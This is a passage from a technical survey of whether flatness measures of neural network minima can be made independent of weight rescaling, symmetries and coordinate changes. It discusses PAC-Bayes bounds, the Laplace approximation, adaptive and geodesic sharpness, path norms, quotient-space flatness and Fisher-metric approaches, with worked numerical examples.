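The bound also includes the average training loss under Q, and this changes too, because a round Gaussian around (10, 0.1) represents different functions from a round Gaussian around (1, 1). In the running example the noise raises the average loss by ½(σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴), ignoring the tiny chance that it makes a negative. With σ = 0.1, the two points compare as follows:

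| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in loss | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 100 | 5,000 |

Neyshabur and colleagues argue that sharpness alone cannot control complexity and must be balanced against the norm. In this example, rescaling makes both terms about fifty times worse, so combining them does not help.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) includes a measure of this type, ‖w‖²/(4σ²) plus terms that do not depend on the weights, where σ is now the amount of noise the trained network tolerates. If we allow the average loss to rise by 0.01, the first term is about 50 at (1, 1) and about 125,000 at (10, 0.1).

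The bounds are still valid despite this. Dziugaite and Roy fitted a separate variance to each weight in Q, and chose the single variance of the prior from a preset list, adding a small term to the bound to account for the choice. On a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, they obtained upper bounds of 16% to 22% on the test error of networks with random weights drawn from Q. The error measured on held-out data was about 3%. But a single prior variance can compensate only for making all the weights larger or smaller together, not for making some larger and others smaller.

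Rescaling the prior as well fixes this. If P had variance 1 for a and 0.0001 for b, and Q had the same variances around (10, 0.1), the divergence would be 100, the same as at (1, 1). We can choose the rescaling even after training, because the rescaled prior gives the same distribution over functions, and Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the bound still holds. Kim and colleagues instead make the spread of both distributions depend on the size of each weight. They point out that some earlier papers repaired the sharpness measure but left other terms in their bounds that depend on scale.

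### The Laplace approximation and the Bayesian reply

Bayesian evidence is the probability that a model gives to the training data, averaged over the prior. Let E(θ) be the negative log-likelihood summed over the training examples, and p(θ) the prior density. The evidence is

Z = ∫ exp(−E(θ)) p(θ) dθ.

A coordinate change does not affect this integral, since p(θ)dθ is the same probability in any coordinates. The integral is too hard to compute for a large network, so researchers often use Laplace's approximation. One version replaces E near a minimum θ* with a quadratic, and p with its value at θ*. If H is now the Hessian of E, and d is the number of parameters, the result is

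−log Z ≈ E(θ*) − log p(θ*) + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π.

Some researchers use the determinant of the Hessian by itself as a measure of flatness. In new coordinates it is det(JᵀHJ) = (det J)²·det H, so it is not invariant. But the prior density changes as well, from p to p·|det J|. The two affected terms become

½ log det Ĥ = ½ log det H + log |det J|

−log p̂(ψ*) = −log p(θ*) − log |det J|

and their sum stays the same.

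As a numerical example, we can describe the network by its slope c = ab, which avoids the zero eigenvalue. With 100 training examples, E = 50(c − 1)² up to a constant, so H = 100 and ½ log det H = 2.30. If we use w = 10c as the parameter instead, H = 1 and ½ log det H = 0. The prior becomes ten times as wide, so its density at the minimum falls to a tenth and −log p rises by the same 2.30.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this cancellation to reply to Dinh and colleagues. They take the prior to be Gaussian with mean zero and inverse variance λ, and add its negative logarithm to the loss to get a cost C. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of C, then

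−log Z ≈ C(θ*) + ½ Σ log(λᵢ/λ).

The sum compares the curvature at the minimum with the curvature of the prior. Roughly, it measures how small a fraction of the prior's parameter space fits the data. Smith and Le argue that rescaling the parameters requires rescaling the regularisation coefficients λ too, because otherwise the model changes. The numerator and denominator of each ratio then change by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

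In the running example, adding a small penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss removes most of the curve of minima. With a and b positive, the only minimum left is close to (1, 1), so (10, 0.1) is no longer a minimum. To move the minimum there, we would have to replace λ with λ/100 for a and 100λ for b, which would leave the evidence unchanged. The reply is therefore right about a model together with its prior. It does not make curvature alone a valid measure, and it does not apply if we rescale the weights but keep the old prior.

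That last case occurs in practice. Pal and Rai, in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, found that the standard Laplace approximation, which uses a round prior, gives different results for rescaled copies of the same network. They remove the variation by choosing one representative from each set of rescaled copies, fitting the approximation there, and carrying the prior back to the original weights. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) reports that the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, is not invariant either, and that this can make Laplace's approximation unstable.

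Even if we transform the prior correctly, the cancellation is exact only if we expand around the minimum of the loss E. Smith and Le expand around the minimum of C, which includes the prior density. A nonlinear coordinate change multiplies that density by a factor that varies from point to point, which moves the minimum of C. In the example with 100 data points and a prior of variance 1, the minimum of C is at c = 0.990. Working with log c moves it to c = 1 and changes the approximate value of −log Z from 2.803 to 2.812. Smith and Le acknowledge in a footnote that some reparameterisations change the approximate evidence, although the exact evidence is invariant.

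The discrepancy can be much larger in a neural network. Kristiadi and colleagues computed the approximate log evidence of a trained network as −212.7 in its ordinary weights and −227.1 after weight normalisation. The loss term was −143.4 both times, so the whole difference came from the other terms. They attribute it to the extra parameters that weight normalisation introduced and to the change in the determinant of the Hessian. Their solution, discussed later in this report, corrects the Hessian with a metric.

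Smith and Le's main test of the evidence used logistic regression, with 784 weights and a bias, on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With true labels, the evidence and the loss on new data were both best at the same strength of regularisation. With random labels, the evidence was always higher for random guessing than for the trained model. These results support using the evidence to predict generalisation, but logistic regression has no hidden units to rescale, so the experiment does not address the dispute with Dinh and colleagues. Smith and Le note that they could not compute the evidence for deep networks.

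### What survives

The parameter count d does not change under a change of coordinates, as Section 1 explained, but it is the same for every network of one architecture. Lau and colleagues describe how it arises in regular models, where the volume of parameters near a minimum with a loss within ε of the lowest value is approximately proportional to ε^(d/2). The exponent d/2 is a valid measure of complexity, but it cannot distinguish one minimum from another. The constant of proportionality can differ between minima, but it depends on the curvature and therefore on the coordinates.

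The count also predicts poorly across architectures. Neyshabur and colleagues found that 32 hidden units were enough to fit the MNIST training set, but that larger networks did better on new images.

The rank of the Hessian at a minimum, meaning the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, is more promising. The Jacobian J of a coordinate change is invertible, so JᵀHJ has the same rank as H. By Sylvester's law of inertia, it also has the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. The Hessian at a minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so the rank already determines these numbers there, but among points where the gradient is zero, the signs distinguish minima from saddles. If the gradient is not zero, the extra term in the transformed Hessian can change both the rank and the signs.

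Unlike the parameter count, the Hessian's rank can differ between minima of one network, even minima that compute the same function. If the running example has no ReLU and the right answer is zero, the loss is ½a²b². The Hessian then has rank 1 at (1, 0) and rank 0 at (0, 0), although both networks output zero for every input. No rescaling takes one point to the other. The rank therefore meets the requirement for symmetries and coordinate changes but not for every change of parameter map. Half the rank is also a lower bound on the learning coefficient, which a later section explains.

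In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) derived exact formulas and upper bounds for the rank of the Hessian in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. They also found that the bounds were close to the ranks they measured numerically in ReLU and tanh networks.

Measuring the rank numerically requires a cutoff below which an eigenvalue counts as zero, and this cutoff makes the result depend on the coordinates again. Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, and we ignore anything below 0.01. The measured rank is 1. If we store the second parameter in units 100 times larger, its eigenvalue becomes 1 and the measured rank becomes 2, although the exact rank is 2 in both cases.

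## Can flatness be made independent of weight rescaling and other symmetries?

Researchers have found several ways to make flatness independent of rescaling. The simplest is to use a suitable product of weight size and curvature, which stays fixed because rescaling changes the two in opposite directions. Other methods sum products of weights, choose one standard version from each set of equivalent networks, or work in the quotient space, where equivalent networks are a single point. These methods can give different values for the same network, because removing a symmetry still leaves more than one way to measure the size of a change.

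### Weighting the curvature by the size of the weights

As the previous section showed, multiplying one layer by λ and compensating in another divides the first layer's Hessian by λ². The squared norm of its weights grows by λ². Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore multiplied the two together. For layer l with weights w_l, their measure is

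κ_l = ‖w_l‖² · λ_max(H_l),

where λ_max(H_l) is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to that layer alone. A second version uses the trace instead. In the running example the second derivative with respect to b is a², so the measure for b is b²a², which is 1 at every minimum. At (10, 0.1), for instance, it is 0.01 × 100. Each layer has its own value, and Petzka and colleagues take the maximum or the sum to get one number for the network.

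The group's later paper, *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, gave this kind of measure its name. A layer multiplies its weights w by the features φ(x) that earlier layers produce, so changing w to w + wA has the same effect as changing φ to φ + Aφ. A change in proportion to the weights therefore corresponds to a change in proportion to the features. According to da Silva and colleagues' summary, the later paper splits the generalisation gap into one term for how representative the training data are and another for how robust the network is to changes in its features. Relative flatness concerns the second term.

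In linear regression with squared loss, the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so κ is a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty used in ridge regression. It therefore ranks solutions by their norm alone.

The measure also fails if we rescale one unit instead of a whole layer. Consider a network with two hidden units that each read one input,

f(x) = b₁·ReLU(a₁x₁) + b₂·ReLU(a₂x₂),

and suppose that the inputs are never negative, that only one of them is nonzero at a time, and that each has an average square of 1. The Hessian for the output weights is then diagonal, with entries a₁² and a₂². If all four weights are 1 and the network fits its data, κ for the output layer is 2 × 1 = 2. Multiplying a₁ by 10 and dividing b₁ by 10 changes it to 1.01 × 100 = 101.

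Petzka and colleagues knew of this problem and also defined a measure for each unit. If w is the vector of weights going into the unit and H is the Hessian with respect to those weights, the measure is wᵀHw. For the output unit above, this is b₁²a₁² + b₂²a₂², which is 2 before and after the rescaling. The measure is invariant even if we multiply each weight by its own constant, provided the function stays the same.

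But wᵀHw only measures how the loss curves when all the unit's weights are scaled by the same factor. For a linear output unit under squared loss, it equals the network's mean squared output. Networks that fit the same training data exactly have the same outputs on those data, so wᵀHw is the same for their output units, and any useful information has to come from the hidden units.

### Adaptive sharpness

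Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, kept the worst-case definition of sharpness but changed the region in which they look for the worst loss. Instead of a ball, they use an ellipsoid whose width along each axis is proportional to the size of that weight. Adaptive sharpness is the largest value of

L(w + ε) − L(w) over all ε with ‖T_w⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where T_w is the diagonal matrix with entries |w₁|, |w₂| and so on.

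To prove invariance, let A be a rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. Each entry of T_w scales by the same factor as its weight, so T_{Aw}⁻¹A = T_w⁻¹. A therefore maps the ellipsoid around w onto the ellipsoid around Aw. Corresponding points have the same loss, so the worst loss is the same in both ellipsoids.

In the running example, we multiply a by 1 + s and b by 1 + t, with s² + t² at most ρ². At every minimum, this changes the product ab to (1 + s)(1 + t), so the worst loss is the same everywhere on the curve. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.0107 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

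In the exact version, a weight of zero cannot move, however strongly the loss depends on it. For numerical stability, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to every entry of T_w, which makes the measure partly dependent on weight rescaling again. With η = 0.01, the weight b at (10,000, 0.0001) can move by about ten times its own size, and the worst loss is more than 50.

Biases cause a different difficulty, because two requirements on their entries in T_w conflict. A unit's bias scales with its incoming weights, which suggests that its entry should scale with the unit, as a weight's does. But Kwon and colleagues point out that the sharpness of ReLU networks also depends on translations of the biases, and that removing this dependence requires a constant entry for each bias. They tested training both with and without normalised biases.

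They also offer a version for convolutional networks in which every weight in a filter can move in proportion to the length of the whole filter. This cancels a rescaling of the entire filter but not of a single input channel, because rescaling one channel changes only some of the filter's weights.

Kwon and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss on new data. One term in the bound is the highest training loss in the ellipsoid, but another increases with the ordinary sum of squared weights, which is the kind of term Kim and colleagues objected to.

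### Adding up paths

Another approach starts from quantities that rescaling never changes. Any path from an input to the output enters each hidden unit through one weight and leaves through another. If we multiply the first by α and divide the second by α, the product of the weights along the path stays the same. The path norm sums the absolute values of these products, or their p-th powers in some versions, over all paths. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro based an optimiser called Path-SGD on this idea in 2015.

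The running example has one path, and its path norm is |ab|. The two-unit network has two paths and a path norm of |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂|, which stays at 2 when we rescale one unit. A large network has too many paths to list, but a single pass through the network gives the sum if we replace each weight with its absolute value, remove the ReLUs and set every input to 1.

The path norm measures size, not flatness, and does not use the training data. But it does constrain the function. If no input changes by more than δ, the output of a ReLU network changes by at most δ times the path norm.

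Two networks that compute the same function can have different path norms. On positive inputs, (−1, 5) and (−1, 7) both output zero, but their path norms are 5 and 7. We can also add a pair of identical hidden units with output weights 100 and −100. Their contributions cancel for every input, but the path norm rises by 200 times the sum of the absolute incoming weights of one unit.

### Choosing a representative

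We can make any measure invariant by always computing it at one standard member of each orbit. Pal and Rai's version of the Laplace approximation works this way. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, describes how Pittorino and colleagues earlier normalised the hidden units and lined up networks that differed by a permutation before studying flat regions and the paths between solutions.

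The result depends on which member we choose. For positive a and b, we can balance the weights so that a = b, or we can set a = 1. In the two-unit network, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂². Suppose one network has learned slopes of 2 and 2 for its two inputs, and another has learned slopes of 3 and 0.5 on a different task.

| Representative | Slopes 2 and 2 | Slopes 3 and 0.5 |
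|---|---|---|
| Balanced weights | 8 | 7 |
| Incoming weights of 1 | 10 | 11.25 |

The second network is flatter under one convention and sharper under the other. Both conventions remove the rescaling symmetry completely.

Taking the lowest value over the whole orbit avoids having to choose a representative. For the Hessian trace, this gives the same values as balancing the weights. Rouchouse and colleagues search the orbit for the smallest PAC-Bayes divergence, and the result is still a valid bound. Sharpness on its own is not a bound, so the argument for taking its lowest value is weaker.

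### Measuring curvature in the quotient space

A measure defined on the quotient space cannot depend on which weights we choose from an orbit. To define curvature there, we also need a metric, which must assign the same length to corresponding steps at every point of an orbit. Otherwise, the curvature would again depend on the choice of weights.

Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima*, worked this out for the rescaling of whole layers. They divide the squared length of a step in each layer by the squared norm of the layer's weights, and add up the results. In the running example, the squared length of a step (da, db) is

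(da/a)² + (db/b)².

A step of (0.1, 0.1) from (1, 1) and a step of (1, 0.01) from (10, 0.1) both have length 0.14. Steps along the curve, in the direction (a, −b), stay within an orbit. Steps at right angles to them under this metric point along (a, b) and represent movement in the quotient space. The curvature in that direction is 2 at every minimum.

Rangamani and colleagues measure flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian under this metric. They estimate it with a version of the power method, which repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector until the direction with the largest eigenvalue dominates. Their metric does not cover rescaling single units, because that can change a layer's norm by a different factor than it changes the weights in that layer.

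### From stable training to generalisation

Miyagawa allows any smooth group of symmetries and tries to prove that flatness in the quotient space leads to good generalisation when the loss is squared loss and the network fits every training example exactly. Quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian of the training loss on the quotient space, so despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum.

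For one example with output f and right answer y, the second derivative of ½(f − y)² is (f′)² + (f − y)f″. When the network fits the data exactly, the second term is zero, so quotient flatness is the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. It measures how much the outputs change with a small step between orbits.

The argument then has three steps.

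1. Stable training implies flatness. Suppose that each training step uses a batch of B examples and a step size η, and that near the solution a step does not, on average, increase the squared distance from it. Then quotient flatness is at most 2B/η.
2. Flatness implies smoothness, meaning that the output changes slowly as the input changes. The first layer multiplies its weights W₁ by the input x, which ties the gradient with respect to W₁ to the gradient with respect to x. If the first is small, so is the second, unless W₁ is large or x is close to zero.
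3. Smoothness implies generalisation if most new inputs lie close to a training example. The network is right at the training example and cannot change much on the way to the new input.

The proof of the first step is short. Write F for quotient flatness, B for the batch size, η for the step size, and A for the average over the batch of the matrices a·aᵀ, where a is the gradient of the output for one example. Near the solution, each training step multiplies the displacement from it by I − ηA. If this does not increase the average squared distance for a displacement in any direction, then η times the average trace of A² is at most twice the average trace of A. The average trace of A is F, and the average trace of A² is at least F²/B, so ηF²/B ≤ 2F and therefore F ≤ 2B/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20 for batches of one example and 640 for batches of 32.

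The third step needs precise assumptions. Each training example has a neighbourhood of radius at most r, and the neighbourhoods do not overlap. Together they contain all but a fraction δ of new inputs, and none has more than ν times its equal share, 1/n. The network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, within r of each training example. The correct function has slope at most S, and neither function exceeds M in size. The average squared error on new inputs is then at most

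2νr²(K·F + S²) + 4M²δ,

where K combines the size of the first layer, the length of the shortest training input and a constant that relates gradients in the first layer to gradients in the quotient space. Miyagawa assumes that this constant exists. Replacing F with 2B/η turns the result into a bound based on the training settings.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about coverage. If every new input lies very close to a training example, any reasonably smooth function that fits the data will do well. Miyagawa acknowledges that the condition is restrictive for spread-out data in many dimensions, where small neighbourhoods contain few new inputs. K also depends on the size of the first layer in one chosen representative, so the bound still uses part of the previous method.

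Another limitation of the stability condition is that it concerns gradient steps in the quotient space, whereas people normally train with gradient steps on the weights. A step size that is stable in the quotient space can be unstable on the weights. In the running example, if we measure length by the change in c = ab, a full-batch quotient step of size 0.1 multiplies the error in c by 0.9 everywhere. Ordinary gradient descent with the same step size is unstable at (10, 0.1), as Section 2 showed.

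Miyagawa's experiments are small. In one, a ReLU network with 10 hidden units was trained on 25 examples with four inputs each. Miyagawa found 11 combinations of step size and batch size that met the stability condition, and all 11 satisfied the bound. In the other, 28 of 32 networks with between 6 and 40 hidden units fitted their training data closely enough to be included, and the error of each was below the bound. Miyagawa drew the test inputs from within 0.15 of the training examples, which guaranteed that the coverage assumption held. These experiments illustrate inequalities that the paper proves, but provide little evidence about whether quotient flatness explains generalisation in practice. Miyagawa describes the empirical evidence as limited, and notes that the formula for flatness fails for cross-entropy loss and that permutations create points where the quotient space is not smooth.

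### Why attention needs more than rescaling

Rescaling stretches or shrinks the weights of a unit, but the symmetry of an attention layer allows any invertible matrix, so it can also mix the weights (Section 1). Each attention head has two such symmetries, one for the query and key weights and one for the value and output weights.

Adaptive sharpness can change under this mixing. Suppose the query weights are (1, 0), the key weights are (1, 0), and the loss is ½(s − 1)², where s is their dot product. With ρ = 0.1, adaptive sharpness is 0.0107. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and the dot product is still 1, but adaptive sharpness falls to 0.0053. The path norm can also change. Query weights (1, 1) and key weights (1, −1) have a dot product of 0 and a path norm of 2. Rotating them to (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41) leaves the dot product at 0 but reduces the path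 norm to 0.

da Silva and colleagues therefore constructed a measure for any part of a network that uses two matrices G and H only through the product GHᵀ. They offer two metrics. For a step (X, Y) in the two matrices, the squared lengths are

- inverse metric: tr((GᵀG)⁻¹XᵀX) + tr((HᵀH)⁻¹YᵀY)
- mixed metric: tr((HᵀH)XᵀX) + tr((GᵀG)YᵀY)

Inserting an invertible matrix changes G, H, X and Y together, and the extra factors cancel. In the running example, the inverse metric is the one Rangamani and colleagues use, and the mixed metric is b²da² + a²db².

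Their measure, geodesic sharpness, looks for the worst loss as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights and consider every direction at right angles to the orbit, with an initial speed of at most ρ.
2. Follow a geodesic in each direction for one unit of time. Geodesics are the counterpart of straight lines under the chosen metric, and they are usually curved in the original weights.
3. Take the largest rise in the training loss at the end of any of these paths.

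In the running example, a and b grow exponentially at the same rate along geodesics of the inverse metric, and their product changes at a constant speed along geodesics of the mixed metric. Replacing the geodesics of the inverse metric with straight lines recovers adaptive sharpness. The table gives the largest rise in loss for ρ = 0.1, including a case where the target is 2x instead of x.

| Region searched | (1, 1), answer x | (10, 0.1), answer x | (1.41, 1.41), answer 2x |
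|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ball | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| Geodesic, inverse metric | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| Geodesic, mixed metric | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

For real attention layers, da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics, so they use a second-order approximation. They also assume that the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, and add a small multiple of the identity to GᵀG in case they are not. This addition makes the measure only approximately invariant, but they report that it did not affect their results when it was small enough.

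*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) also studies the quotient space of transformers, but does not focus on sharpness. It starts from the largest group of symmetries that act on each attention head separately, and finds that at typical parameters the quotient is a smooth space in which each point corresponds to one orbit.

### The choice of lengths

Quotienting does not determine the metric, and the choice of metric can change how sharp one minimum is relative to another, as the last column of the table shows. The inverse and mixed metrics both respect the symmetry exactly, but fitting 2x gives a minimum about four times as sharp as fitting x under the inverse metric, and an equally sharp one under the mixed metric.

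The difference comes from how each metric measures distance in the quotient space. With a and b positive, we can measure the distance between orbits by the change in c = ab, in log c or in c². If the target function is 2x, the loss is ½(c − 2)², and its second derivative at the minimum is 1 with respect to c, 4 with respect to log c and 1/16 with respect to c². If the target is x, these values are 1, 1 and 1/4. The network that fits 2x is therefore sharper than the one that fits x if we use log c, but flatter if we use c².

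The overall scale of the metric is also arbitrary. Multiplying all lengths by 10 divides quotient flatness by 100. This does not affect Miyagawa's final bound on the error in terms of flatness, because K grows by the same factor, but the value of quotient flatness has no meaning until we fix the metric. Miyagawa takes the metric as given. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing a metric to preconditioning, which rescales directions to make an optimisation problem easier, and report similar results for both of their metrics.

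One way to avoid an arbitrary choice of lengths is to measure a step by how much it changes the network's outputs on the training inputs. Dong and Cheng do this and prove that it gives a proper metric on the regular part of the quotient space. In the running example, this means measuring the change in c. But under squared loss, the Hessian at an exact fit also measures the squared change in the outputs. The curvature relative to this metric is therefore the same in every direction and at every exact fit, and the trace depends only on the number of dimensions and the number of training examples. Flatness measured this way cannot distinguish one exact fit from another on the same data.

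## Can flatness be made independent of coordinates by tracking a metric?

Kristiadi and colleagues show that flatness is the same in every coordinate system if one divides the curvature of the loss by a metric and transforms the metric along with the coordinates. Flatness still depends on which metric one starts with.

They illustrate the problem with networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached minima with an average Hessian trace of 1,532 and a generalisation gap of 5.2 percentage points. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reached a trace of 1,930 and a gap of 7.2 points. The SGD networks were therefore flatter and generalised better. But if we store the SGD weights at half their size and have the network double them before use, the trace becomes 6,144. If we store them at twice their size and have the network halve them, the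 trace becomes 384, and in both cases the gap is still 5.2 points.

### Dividing by a metric

A metric G gives a small step δ the squared length δᵀGδ. In new coordinates the same step has components ε, with δ = Jε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. The step keeps its length only if the metric becomes JᵀGJ. At a minimum the Hessian H follows the same rule, as Section 3 showed. Dividing one by the other gives

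(JᵀGJ)⁻¹(JᵀHJ) = J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J.

The outer factors J⁻¹ and J do not affect the trace, the determinant or the eigenvalues, so all three are the same in both coordinate systems. Away from a minimum, the ordinary Hessian does not transform this way, so it needs a correction computed from the metric and the gradient of the loss.

Kristiadi and colleagues use a one-dimensional example with the loss θ² and the new parameter ψ = 3θ. The second derivative of the loss is 2 with respect to θ and 2/9 with respect to ψ. If the metric assigns a unit step in θ a squared length of 1, it assigns a unit step in ψ a squared length of 1/9, because that step changes θ by 1/3. Dividing the second derivative by the squared length of a unit step gives 2 in both coordinates.

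The cancellation also works for nonlinear changes of coordinates. In the Section 4 example where the right answer was 2x, switching from the slope c to log c raised the second derivative at the minimum from 1 to 4. Near that minimum, a small step in log c changes c by twice as much. The metric scales with the square of this factor, so it also rises from 1 to 4, and the ratio of the second derivative to the metric remains 1.

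Tracking the metric also fixes the Laplace approximation from Section 3, where a change of coordinates moved the peak of the density. Dividing the density by √det G gives a density per unit of volume under the metric, which peaks at the same network in all coordinates. In the example with 100 data points, the minimum stays at c = 0.990 when we switch to log c, and the approximate value of −log Z stays at 2.803. But this works only for coordinate changes. If weight normalisation leaves the length of v free, JᵀGJ has a zero eigenvalue, so its determinant is zero and we cannot divide by the square root.

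### Any metric will do

The cancellation works for any metric we choose. The table gives the trace of G⁻¹H at two minima of the running example for three metrics, with a and b positive.

| Metric | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean in a and b | 2 | 100.01 |
| Euclidean in log a and log b | 2 | 2 |
| Euclidean in a and b, times (a² + b²)²/4 | 2 | 0.04 |

The values in each row do not depend on the coordinates. In logarithmic coordinates, for instance, every entry of the Hessian is 1 and the first metric has entries a² and b² on its diagonal, so the trace at (10, 0.1) is 1/100 + 1/0.01, which is again 100.01. But the choice of metric determines whether the second minimum is sharper than the first, equally sharp or flatter, so we can still reorder minima, as Dinh and colleagues could by choosing coordinates.

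Invariance to coordinates is therefore easy to achieve, and the hard part is justifying a metric. Kristiadi and colleagues accept this and write that invariance should not decide the choice of metric. They leave aside symmetries, which remain a separate problem (Section 1), as the fiftyfold difference in the first row shows.

One of their suggestions is to take the metric from the optimiser. Plain gradient descent implies the Euclidean metric, and Adam implies one built from averages of squared gradients. The minima Adam finds are much sharper than SGD's when measured this way. This may be useful for studying training, but it is an odd measure of a finished network's complexity. If both optimisers stopped at the same weights, the network would have two different sharpness values even though it generalises the same way in both cases.

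### The case for the Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix F comes from the model. As Section 1 explained, ½δᵀFδ approximates the divergence between the predictions before and after a small step δ, so a step is long if it changes the predictions a lot. Recomputing F in new coordinates gives JᵀFJ automatically, so we do not have to keep track of the original coordinates. The same property makes F respect symmetries. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a family of matrices transforms this way, so this property alone does not single out F.

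*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* cites a stronger argument for using the Fisher metric, a theorem of Čencov. Up to an overall scale, the Fisher metric is the only metric on a space of distributions that stays the same when we replace the data with a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about the parameters.

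Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, reaches the same metric by counting distributions. With N data points, we will often fail to tell two nearby distributions apart if N times the divergence between them is below some constant. The parameters that we cannot tell apart from θ then fill an ellipsoid around it whose volume is proportional to 1/√det F(θ). To give every distinguishable distribution the same weight, we need a prior density proportional to √det F, which is the Jeffreys prior. The probability it assigns to a set of distributions does not depend on the coordinates.

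### A description length that does not depend on coordinates

With this prior, Balasubramanian expands minus the logarithm of the probability that a family of models gives to the data. Let θ̂ be the best-fitting parameters, d the number of parameters, and H the Hessian at θ̂ of the average negative log-likelihood. Leaving out terms that vanish as N grows, the result is

−log P(data | θ̂) + (d/2)·log(N/2π) + log V + ½·log(det H/det F), where V = ∫√det F dθ.

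The first term measures fit, and the others measure complexity. V is proportional to the number of distinguishable distributions in the family, so a family that can produce more of them has a longer description. The last term is half the logarithm of the determinant of G⁻¹H, with F as the metric G. It compares the distributions that fit well with those we cannot tell apart from the best one, and favours families in which many distinguishable distributions fit well. Rissanen's 1996 description-length approximation consists of the first three terms.

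In the running example, let the slope c lie between 0 and 2, with noise of variance 1. F is 1 everywhere, so V = 2. With 100 data points, the second and third terms are 1.38 and 0.69 and the last is zero, so the complexity is 2.08 nats. If we use w = 10c instead, F falls to 0.01 but the interval is ten times as wide, so V is still 2.

If c is written as ab, F has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²) and determinant zero, as Section 1 showed. V is therefore zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the last term contains 0/0. The formula no longer gives a usable answer, even though the family of functions has not changed.

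The derivation assumed that F is positive definite at the best fit. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, likewise states Rissanen's approximation for regular models only. Balasubramanian calls degenerate maxima the most important difficulty and suggests partly addressing it by using separate coordinates for the directions that do not affect the fit and integrating over them first. That works on a smooth curve of minima such as ab = 1. If the target value of ab is instead zero, and a and b can take any sign, the minima form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. The Hessian vanishes there, and no single set of coordinates separates the directions that affect the fit from those that do not.

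*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) concludes that the classical theory does not apply to neural networks, and builds a version for singular models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in such models the learning coefficient, which does not require a metric, replaces d/2 in the complexity penalty.

Even where the formula works, V is the same for every network of one architecture, so only the last term could distinguish a simpler trained network from a more complex one with the same training loss.

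### Dividing by a matrix that has no inverse

The most direct way to use F as a metric is to measure sharpness by the trace of F⁻¹H. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* does this and proves invariance by the cancellation above. But F has no inverse in the running example. The same problem arises in ReLU networks generally, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weights without changing any prediction, so F is zero in that direction.

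F also lacks an inverse when there are many more parameters than data, because its rank is at most N(K − 1) when averaged over N examples with K classes. In *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022) computed F for a small three-class network with 5,393 parameters and found a few large eigenvalues, with the rest close to zero.

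*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* assumes that F is positive definite near every minimum, although its MNIST experiments use a ReLU network. In practice the paper adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of F, which is called damping. Damping makes the matrix invertible, but λ is the same in every direction only in one coordinate system. The next table shows the trace of (F + λI)⁻¹H in the running example.

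| λ | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

As λ grows, the measure approaches the ordinary Hessian trace divided by λ, and rescaled copies again get different values. The measure also depends on the choice of coordinates again. With λ = 1, its value at (10, 0.1) is 0.99 if we use a and b, and 0.67 if we use their logarithms and add the damping term anew in those coordinates. We could instead transform the damping term as part of the metric, which Kristiadi and colleagues allow. That would make the measure independent of coordinates, but its values at the two points would still differ.

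The estimator also keeps only the diagonal of F. Kristiadi and colleagues note that such an approximation transforms correctly only if the change of coordinates acts on each parameter separately. At (1, 1), for example, the ratios of the diagonal entries of H to those of F sum to 2. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each matrix has only one nonzero entry, and the sum is 1.

Rescaling a layer, however, acts on each weight separately. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* reports that its estimate changed somewhat under rescaling, and attributes this to re-estimating the diagonal. But the diagonal entries of H and F change by the same factor, so the remaining variation has to come from damping or sampling noise. To achieve exact invariance, the paper recommends K-FAC, which approximates each layer's part of F by a product of two smaller matrices. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, however, K-FAC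 is also invariant only under a restricted class of changes of coordinates.

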